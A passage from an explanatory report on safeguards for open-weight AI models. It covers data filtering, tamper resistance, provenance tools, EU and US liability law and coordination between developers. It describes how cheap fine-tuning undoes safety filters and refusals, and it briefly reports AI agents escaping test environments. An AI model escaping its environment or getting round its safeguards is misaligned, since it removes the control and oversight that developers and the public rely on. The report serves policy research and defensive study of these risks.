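They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered collection and others on filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had caught, about 8% of the main collection. When the researchers used the second stage, it took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Most of that filtering work depends on the amount of text, so its share should be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same collection.

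The researchers tested the models on harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone plan a biological attack. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, so they first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version that didn't show the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

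The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing text at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding an unlearning method prevented the models from using the summaries this way, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

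How much this matters is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. But experts are better than beginners at finding and using such papers. If the same is true of models, a filtered model would still be less helpful than an unfiltered one with access to the same papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

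Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It worked here because the knowledge was precise and came from a small part of the training text. It has done much less to stop models from producing toxic language, which takes no special knowledge. Hacking may be the hardest case, because models learn to attack and repair software from the same text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. The best evidence for filtering comes from biology, but the clearest recent gains in open models' dangerous abilities have been in hacking.

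### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a ten-thousand-step attack of the kind used in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50 in rental fees.

That price applies only if the attacker already has the text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data may be the real obstacle. They note that the biology questions and documents they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble because it takes more expertise. Filtering a model's training data therefore works best when the knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere, but nobody has measured how good an attacker's data has to be.

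Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a case where the data left out of training is easy to find. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text, and can help biologists predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the models' weights and often leave virus data out of training as a precaution. The researchers trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some without any virus proteins.

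The filter worked as intended, and worked better in larger models. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became much better at predicting mutations in viruses. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viruses, but 99% as much on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which are in public databases. This restored the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model.

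The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. But the researchers trained each model only once, and they measured skill with virus proteins, not the ability to cause harm. When they removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly lost skill with those families and couldn't make up for it from the others, so controlling access to the most sensitive data might work where filtering a published model doesn't.

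### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, out of the training text and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without it. They trained both models to stop refusing. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

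However, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject from the training data, while OpenAI only reduced the material on part of one. If 200 documents explain a laboratory technique, a model trained on 100 of them may learn it just as well. OpenAI also didn't train the same model with and without the reduction, so other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini may have hidden an effect. The comparison is good evidence that a mild reduction doesn't make a model safe, but it provides little evidence about strict filtering.

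Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since halving the amount made so little difference.

### More precise filters and active suppression

A strict filter also removes useful text, because it may discard a long article on farming over one paragraph about a dangerous disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. Its experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the filter had a stronger effect in larger models.

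Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the documents that a filter removes. They trained a model on filtered text in the normal way, adjusting its weights to predict the text better. But after every 50 steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The experiment supports an earlier suggestion by Casper and colleagues that methods for resisting tampering might work better during the original training than after it.

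To compare the methods, Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical research papers an attacker would need to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one:

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
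| Filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, suppression made the attacker use about 20 times as much text as filtering alone did. This advantage grew with model size. General performance hardly suffered, but knowledge of biology declined somewhat.

But 2.09 million tokens is still only about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion used to train a model of this size, so an attacker could undo the suppression with very little training. (The figures are much lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two studies measured recovery differently.) The largest model tested was also tiny by current standards, with less than a thousandth of the parameters of Amazon's Ergo. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, suppression could become a serious barrier in the largest models, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

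Maiwald and colleagues describe other research that tries to confine a dangerous ability to a small part of the weights during training. The developer could then delete that part before publishing and keep the full version for trusted users. If this worked at scale, vaccine researchers could still use a capable model, but the public weights would not contain the same ability. A developer would also give up less by publishing safely.

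A developer can also keep part of a model on its own server and let the rest run on the user's computer, an approach Casper and colleagues discuss. The user then can't run the model alone, but the constant traffic between the two computers slows it down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Such a model isn't really open-weight, so the method is more useful as a stage before full release than as a substitute for it.

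The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of all these techniques a key gap in the evidence. Existing studies measure how much fine-tuning researchers needed to restore an ability, but not how many criminals would give up or turn to another model if restoring it cost $5,000 instead of $50.

### Tracing altered copies

When safeguards fail, knowing which model an altered copy came from helps the original model's developer study the failure and helps hosting platforms find similar copies. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of tool for tracing models, usually called provenance tools.

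A watermark is a hidden pattern the developer puts into the weights, or an unusual response the model gives to a secret prompt. Many watermarks disappear when somebody fine-tunes the model, merges it with another, or compresses it to run on a smaller machine. People do these things for ordinary reasons, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

Heritage tests need no preparation by the developer. They compare the weights of two models and estimate whether one descends from the other. Each comparison takes fairly little compute, but Hugging Face held more than 2 million models in October 2025, and checking a new upload against all of them could take that many comparisons. The tests also work less well on models that combine several parents, and on models trained on another model's answers, which may share none of its weights.

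Proof of training uses cryptography to let a developer show how it trained a model while keeping the data private. In principle, a company could prove that it had left out certain harmful documents, so a hospital choosing a model wouldn't have to trust the company's claim. But the calculations require far too much computing power to be practical for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

None of these tools can find a copy that a criminal keeps at home. They are most useful for publicly shared derivatives, where a better watermark might replace some of the labels that disappeared after a few rounds of fine-tuning in Xu and colleagues' study.

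### What developers report

Casper and colleagues' survey of the documentation for ten popular open models, which they chose in October 2025, shows how little of this research had reached published models. They looked for any mention of five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Model families that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 |
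| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Provenance tools | 0 |

The six models whose documentation mentioned data were Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4. The documents for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 each spent no more than three sentences on it, and only IBM's for Granite had a whole section. Some of the descriptions concerned data for later safety training, which probably adds less tamper resistance than filtering the original training text. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five. Documentation for image and video models was no better, even for those that people often use to make deepfakes. Among those in the survey, only the documentation for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned choosing data for safety.

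Casper and colleagues stress that a company that reports no safeguards may still have used some. They also didn't judge whether the safeguards worked, so a company that described an ineffective filter would count among the six.

The survey is also a year old, and some developers have since done more. The survey's row for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was blank, but the company later delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while selected partners used the model. Thinking Machines tested altered copies of its Inkling models before publishing them. These steps affect testing and release timing, but they don't make the published weights any harder to alter.

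### Who pays and who gains

Applying a filter costs little, but finding out whether it works is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had to train several models from scratch to compare them. A company that tries a new filter on a large model may learn only at the end of training that the filter failed, and may have to start again. Once somebody has done this work and published it, every other developer can use the result for free. This is the same problem as with the shared testing tool in the earlier example, except that the benefits of the research are harder to predict.

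Much of the public research has come from organisations that don't sell leading models. Seven of the ten researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and the others at the nonprofit EleutherAI. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips they used to develop the filters. Maiwald and colleagues used a supercomputer funded by the British government, and Glarou and Jaggi work at EPFL, a Swiss public university. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* used computing from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and from an American programme funded by the National Science Foundation.

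Companies have done some of the work. OpenAI paid for the tests on gpt-oss and published the results. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering their training data gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had found it or whether the filtering had helped. A company that keeps these details to itself protects its own model, while others have to repeat the experiments.

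Özcan and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to pay for safeguards as the first line of defence, and treat this investment as part of the responsibility that comes with openness. That would put the cost on those who choose to release the models. However, a developer that bears only a small share of the harm from misuse has little reason to pay voluntarily.

Even a company that cared about all the harm might not filter its model. Suppose that two equally capable models are about to be released, and attackers can use either. Filtering only one would prevent very little harm, because attackers would choose the other. One successful effort is enough to invent a safeguard, but the safeguard protects the public only if every developer of a comparable model uses it before an unprotected model of that strength becomes public.

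Researchers have their own reasons to avoid working on safeguards for open weights. Casper and colleagues note that enough effort will eventually defeat any such safeguard, so a project can take years and end in a partial success that somebody breaks a few months later. They still think the work is worthwhile, because several imperfect measures together can reduce harm considerably, and they expect the work to help open models avoid a backlash.

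Researchers can't always publish everything either. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents their filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code, because a study of how to undo a safeguard is also useful to someone who wants to undo one. Other scientists then have to rebuild some of the work before they can check it, which makes the research less of a public good than a paper with open data.

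### Institutes, shared tools and alliances

Government institutes have made the most direct attempt to fill the gap. The UK AI Security Institute has committed staff and computing, and has helped produce two of the main studies of filtering and a set of models that anyone can use for further experiments. This is much like one large member of a group paying for something that everybody else enjoys. It works as long as the British government is willing to pay, and it suits research, where one good result is enough. But the institute can't make a company in California or Beijing filter its training data.

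International groups have so far produced mostly guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists safer open-weight models as a priority and calls for combining better training data, unlearning and tests after tampering. The guide by Tse and colleagues draws on workshops in Paris and Shanghai. Such guidance can keep groups from duplicating one another's work, but it doesn't fund the experiments.

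Shared tools have attracted company money more easily. ROOST, a nonprofit that began in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, offers free software for finding and reviewing harmful content online. It also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that sorts text according to rules written by the user. These tools help small companies that couldn't afford to build their own. The sponsors also need them for their own services, which helps to explain why companies will pay for this kind of safety. But the tools are filters around a model and protect only the services that choose to run them.

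The Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in July 2026, faces the same test. To fill the gap that Casper and colleagues describe, it would have to pay for safeguards built into the weights as well as external tools, and persuade developers who aren't members to use them.

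## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

Determined fine-tuning can remove any known safeguard, so some altered copies of open models will do harm, and the victims will want someone to pay. Liability law lets victims claim compensation after the harm. Regulation imposes duties beforehand, and officials enforce them with fines that don't go to the victims. The European Union now has both kinds of law covering AI, while the main American state laws on advanced models are regulation.

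### Why ordinary lawsuits often fail

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model until it stops refusing requests, then uploads the copy under a false name. A stranger uses it to break into a clinic's computers and destroy its records. In most legal systems, the clinic has to show that somebody was careless and that this caused its loss. The developer can answer that its own model would have refused. The hobbyist may have no money, and the attacker may live abroad. Courts are often reluctant to make a careless person pay for a crime that someone else chose to commit.

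The clinic must also prove which model the attacker used. The developer usually can't help because, as Tse and colleagues note, it has no way to trace misuse of downloaded weights back to a source. Suppose the clinic has a 50% chance of proving that the attacker used the hobbyist's copy, a 40% chance of then finding the hobbyist, and a 50% chance that the hobbyist can pay. Its overall chance of compensation is 10%. If it lost €200,000, its claim is worth €20,000 on average, which may not cover its legal fees. A hobbyist who expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm also has little reason to be careful.

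### What the AI Act requires of open models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and supplies it in the EU under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere and needn't charge for the model. In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) counts a direct download as one way of supplying a model.

Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is about enough operations to train a model with one billion parameters, so most well-known open-weight models qualify.

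| Duty of the provider | Ordinary closed model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
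| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. These conditions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, don't include releasing the training code or data, so an open-weight model can qualify even if specialists wouldn't call it open source. The MIT licence should be permissive enough, but a restrictive one like Llama's probably isn't.

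The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that openness provides. But letting outsiders inspect a model's weights doesn't stop criminals from using them, so the exemption excludes the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others with equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider can contest the label, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Under the guidelines, a model with good safeguards still has systemic risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

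The boundary moves as models improve, because the Act compares each model with "the most advanced models" of the day. The developer of an open model six months behind the best closed ones could therefore argue that the model falls below the boundary. Falling below it would not make the model's ability to find flaws in a hospital's software any less dangerous. The burden of proof would be on the developer, and the Commission could reject its argument.

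### The one-third rule for modifiers

Somebody who fine-tunes another developer's model can also become a provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale (2025). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the amount used in the original training, a fixed threshold applies instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of the Act's 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other model, it is a third of the 10²³ operations in the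 Commission's guidelines, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. The computing needed to train a given model grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so if the developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. A firm that fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens reaches one hundred-thousandth of that amount.

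The Commission's test measures how large a change is, not how dangerous it is. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the heaviest attack on the filtered models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training. Someone who makes a safe model dangerous will therefore almost never become its provider, while a company that uses a lot of compute to improve a model's Polish might. The Commission could still treat a small but dangerous change as significant, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

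A modifier that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Below the threshold, a modifier may still have duties for the product it builds. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes several. The maker of a chatbot must let users know they are dealing with AI. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will apply from December 2027. A ban added in 2026 covers AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with it.

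The ban could help with the altered image models discussed earlier, because it also covers supplying a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images, even if the company never intended them. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one until somebody builds it into a program.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also evaluate models and, in serious cases, restrict their availability in the EU. For an open model, a restriction could stop the official download but wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

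So far the office has mostly asked questions. It prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq, some covered safety, outside testing and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. Some recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the office is at least trying to apply the rules to companies from the countries where most of the top open models are made.

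In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). These agents ran on the companies' own systems. The developer of an open model would find it much harder to report an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer.

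*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners urge EU leaders to follow the office's requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims such as how much computation a provider used. Without such checks, a developer could avoid the systemic-risk rules by reporting a figure just below 10²⁵ operations.

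Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The new Product Liability Directive

None of this compensates victims, but in Europe they can seek compensation under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive that left software's status uncertain.

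The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. A European Parliament summary has "after 9 December", but the EU corrected the legal text in May 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, 9 December is also the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. An open model published in the summer of 2026 therefore falls under the old rules, but a product built from it in 2027 falls under the new ones.

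The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the victim only needs to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company disproves it.

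The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its introductory recitals, uploading such software to an open repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. Charging for it does, and so does collecting users' personal data in return, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds free, non-commercial software into a product it sells, the company, rather than the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it.

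The directive therefore doesn't cover a university that publishes a model for research. It is less clear whether it covers a company that gives away weights and sells a hosted version of the same model. The recitals treat some free products as commercial, such as those supplied in a sponsoring campaign, and free weights that advertise a paid service look similar. But the company could argue that it only uploaded free software to an open repository. Until courts decide, most of the leading open-weight developers won't know whether the directive covers their releases.

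A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A developer that tests altered copies of its open model, as Tse and colleagues recommend, has foreseen that people will remove the model's refusals. Removing them might then not count as a substantial modification, which could leave the careful developer more exposed to liability than one that had never considered the possibility. Courts could avoid this result by treating anyone who sells an altered model under their own name as a manufacturer, as the directive's definition allows.

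The original developer has a defence if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It can lose this defence if the product stayed within its control and lacked a necessary safety update, and "control" includes being able to supply updates. The owner of a hosted model can clearly supply them, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, and courts may disagree about whether that is enough to count as control.

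### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used solely for work and any data used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own. Neither the clinic in the earlier example nor a pensioner whose savings went to a fraudster using an open model would get anything under these rules. Both could still sue under national law, with the difficulties already described.

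Suppose instead that the attack on the clinic injured a patient. She would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. She might argue that it was defective because anyone can remove its refusals. The developer would struggle to argue that science couldn't have discovered this defect, since it is well known that refusals can be removed. But a court might decide that people aren't entitled to expect a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. If the court did find a defect, the attacker's part in the crime would not reduce what the developer owed her.

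### Open-source stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

A third European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Companies that sell these products must fix flaws and supply security updates, and most of their duties begin in December 2027. Much commercial software depends on free programs maintained by nonprofit foundations, which could not afford to meet the same duties. The Act therefore gives these foundations lighter duties as "open-source software stewards".

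A steward is an organisation that gives lasting, systematic support to free software meant for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in the development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine it for failing to meet these obligations.

The steward role would suit a nonprofit that maintains an open model for companies to build on, but it isn't meant for a company like Alibaba that makes money from its models. It is unclear whether the role covers models at all, because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that a program reads. Even if it does, the steward would be responsible only for its own model, not for copies that other people modify.

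### American state laws

California came close to making developers responsible for derivatives. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing extreme harm, such as mass casualties. Someone who modified a model would have taken over as its developer only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer of an open model would therefore have been responsible for changes it could neither see nor prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

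California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

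SB 53 does not exempt open weights, but it also imposes no general duty to prevent harm from other people's derivatives. A company's own fine-tuning counts towards the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a firm that only adapts someone else's model will fall far short of it. Because the threshold is ten times the EU's, an open model can be classed as having systemic risk under EU law without being covered by SB 53.

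As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law gives people harmed by an altered model a new right to compensation. They would have to sue under a state's ordinary rules on negligence or defective products.

### A German app built on a Chinese model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model under the MIT licence and sells access to a hosted version. In January 2027 a German firm fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of repair manuals. It uploads the modified model to a hosting platform, where anyone can download it for free, and sells an app that uses the model to give home repair advice. The app tells a customer that a cable is safe to touch. He gets an electric shock, which costs him €60,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

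**The German firm** owes him compensation. It sells the app under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. He has to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that its advice led to his injury, but not that the firm was careless. A disclaimer in the firm's terms of use won't protect it, and it can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the Chinese company. A court could reduce the award if he was careless himself, for instance if he ignored a clear warning.

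**The Chinese company** may also owe the customer compensation, as the manufacturer of a defective component. That depends on whether its free release counts as commercial and whether the fault was already in the weights. Openness helps the customer because an expert can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question and compare their answers, which would be much harder if the original were closed.

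If both companies are liable, he can claim the full €60,000 from either, and will probably choose the one in Germany. The German company can then try to recover a share from the other, but it would have to collect the money in China, and the MIT licence disclaims liability to people who use the model. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets victims claim from its importer or its EU representative. But the AI Act exempts most open-source developers from appointing a representative, so there may not be one.

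**The hosting platform** probably owes nothing, because this customer bought the app directly from the firm. The directive applies only to platforms on which consumers buy from traders, and only when the platform leads buyers to think that it is behind the product. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU within a month.

Under the AI Act, the German firm must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but its fine-tuning is far too small to make the firm the model's provider. The Chinese company must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, and must do much more if the model poses systemic risk.

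Small changes to the story make a large difference:

| Change | Who would probably pay under the directive |
|---|---|
| The fault came only from the fine-tuning | The German firm alone |
| The German firm is bankrupt | The Chinese company, if it is liable at all; otherwise perhaps a national compensation scheme, if one exists |
| The customer is a company that lost business | Nobody |
| A hobbyist altered the free copy and gave it to the victim | Probably nobody, unless the fault was already in a commercially released model |

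### Strict liability for developers

Some of these gaps would close if the original developer had to pay for all harm from its model and every derivative, however careful it had been. Victims would know whom to sue, and the defendant would usually be a company that could afford to pay damages. The developer would also have a strong reason to invest in safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

Such a rule would also stop useful releases. In the earlier example, two releases each caused harm of 20. The one that left society worse off earned its developer 5. If that developer bore all the harm instead of a tenth, it would expect 5 − 20 = −15 and keep the weights private, which is the right result. The release that left society better off cost its developer 1, so under full liability that developer would expect −1 − 20 = −21. A subsidy of 4 was enough to get it published when the developer bore a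 tenth of the harm, but under full liability the subsidy would have to exceed 21.

Developers of open models receive only a small part of the benefit their models create, so making them pay for all the harm would push them towards keeping their weights private. The owner of a closed model can add the expected cost of lawsuits to its price, but the developer of a free model cannot.

### Liability for the modifier or deployer

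The company that sells a product knows what the product is for, can test it for that purpose and can charge enough to cover the risk. Under Calabresi's principle, that company should often pay for accidents with the product. But small firms can't pay for large accidents.

Suppose a firm with assets of €2 million sells a product that has a 10% chance of causing €10 million of harm. Tests costing €300,000 would cut the chance to 2%. The tests are worth buying because they reduce the expected harm from €1 million to €200,000. But the firm can't lose more than the €2 million it owns, so its own expected loss falls only from €200,000 to €40,000. Spending €300,000 would save it only €160,000, so a firm that cares only about its own money will skip the tests.

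Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer covering the full €10 million would charge about €1 million without the tests and €200,000 with them, so the firm would buy the tests to save €800,000 in premiums. The insurer would have to judge the risk, which is difficult for a product with no record of accidents. Some small firms would also be unable to afford the cover, though that may be the right outcome if their product really does cause that much harm on average.

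Insurance doesn't help with people who remove safeguards on purpose, because anonymous uploaders won't buy a policy and criminals won't worry about a civil claim. Only the developer could have made the safeguards harder to remove, before the model was released.

A negligence rule would give the developer a reason to do so, because the developer would pay for harm only if it neglected precautions such as testing altered copies or filtering the most dangerous biology out of the training data. If this care costs 1 and reduces the harm from the useful release from 20 to 12, a careful developer expects −1 − 1 = −2, so a subsidy of 3 is enough to get the model published. Under strict liability, the same developer would also pay for the remaining harm of 12 and would expect −14.

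But under a negligence rule, a careful developer can still publish a model that does more harm than good, because it isn't liable for harm that its precautions don't prevent. The rule also needs a standard that courts can apply, and good practice for open models is changing quickly. Voluntary release frameworks, such as the one from Concordia AI and Z.AI, could give courts a starting point.

The most workable division is to hold sellers strictly liable for injuries to individuals, much as the new directive does, and developers liable for neglecting known precautions. This division is weakest for the largest disasters. A biological attack could cause more harm than even the richest developer could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter that developer too little, as it does a small firm. For models that might make such an attack possible, legal requirements have to apply before the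 weights are public.

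## Whether companies and countries can agree on limits

A law that regulates models before release binds only developers under its jurisdiction. If a developer elsewhere publishes an equally dangerous model, the law will have done little more than delay the danger. Supporters of free release often conclude that restraint is pointless, while supporters of testing conclude that countries have to exercise restraint together. Which conclusion is right depends largely on how many developers could publish such a model and why one of them might.

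### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises even when everyone means well. In one of its examples, scientists looking for an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air, and have to decide whether to publish the discovery. Any one of them can publish it, and nobody can undo that. The scientist who publishes will tend to be the one who most underestimates the harm, so the group will publish more often than its typical member thinks wise.

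Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release. Each independently tests its own model, has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and publishes the model if it makes that mistake. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

| Developers with such a model | Chance that at least one publishes |
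|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If six of the ten promised never to publish such a model, the chance would fall from 40% to 19%. Restraint by some developers therefore helps a good deal when the danger comes from honest mistakes. But if one of the other four will publish the model regardless of its test results, restraint only delays publication.

The calculation holds only if the developers' mistakes are independent. But developers use similar tests, so they will sometimes miss the same problem. If 3 of the 5 percentage points come from a blind spot that all ten share, and the rest from errors specific to each developer, the chance of a release is about 21%.

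The calculation also assumes that each developer decides alone. If the ten voted and published only if at least six judged the model safe, the chance that they would wrongly release it would be about three in a million if their mistakes were independent, but 3% with the shared blind spot, because voting can't correct a mistake that everybody makes.

Sharing test results helps even without a vote. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each developer's test is right 95% of the time. A developer whose own test finds no danger should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%. If it then learns that two others independently tested equivalent models and found them dangerous, it should raise that figure to 95%. The others have to share their results for this to work, because the developer can't infer them from the fact that the others kept their weights private. A company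 that sells access would keep the weights of a harmless model private too.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that the reverse problem arises when any one member of a group can block an action. If each of ten developers had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless model dangerous, requiring all ten to agree would block about 40% of harmless releases.

### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

In July 2026, American officials had to decide what to do about Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer they didn't control. The company launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Within a day, the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of how well models program the visible parts of websites, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026).

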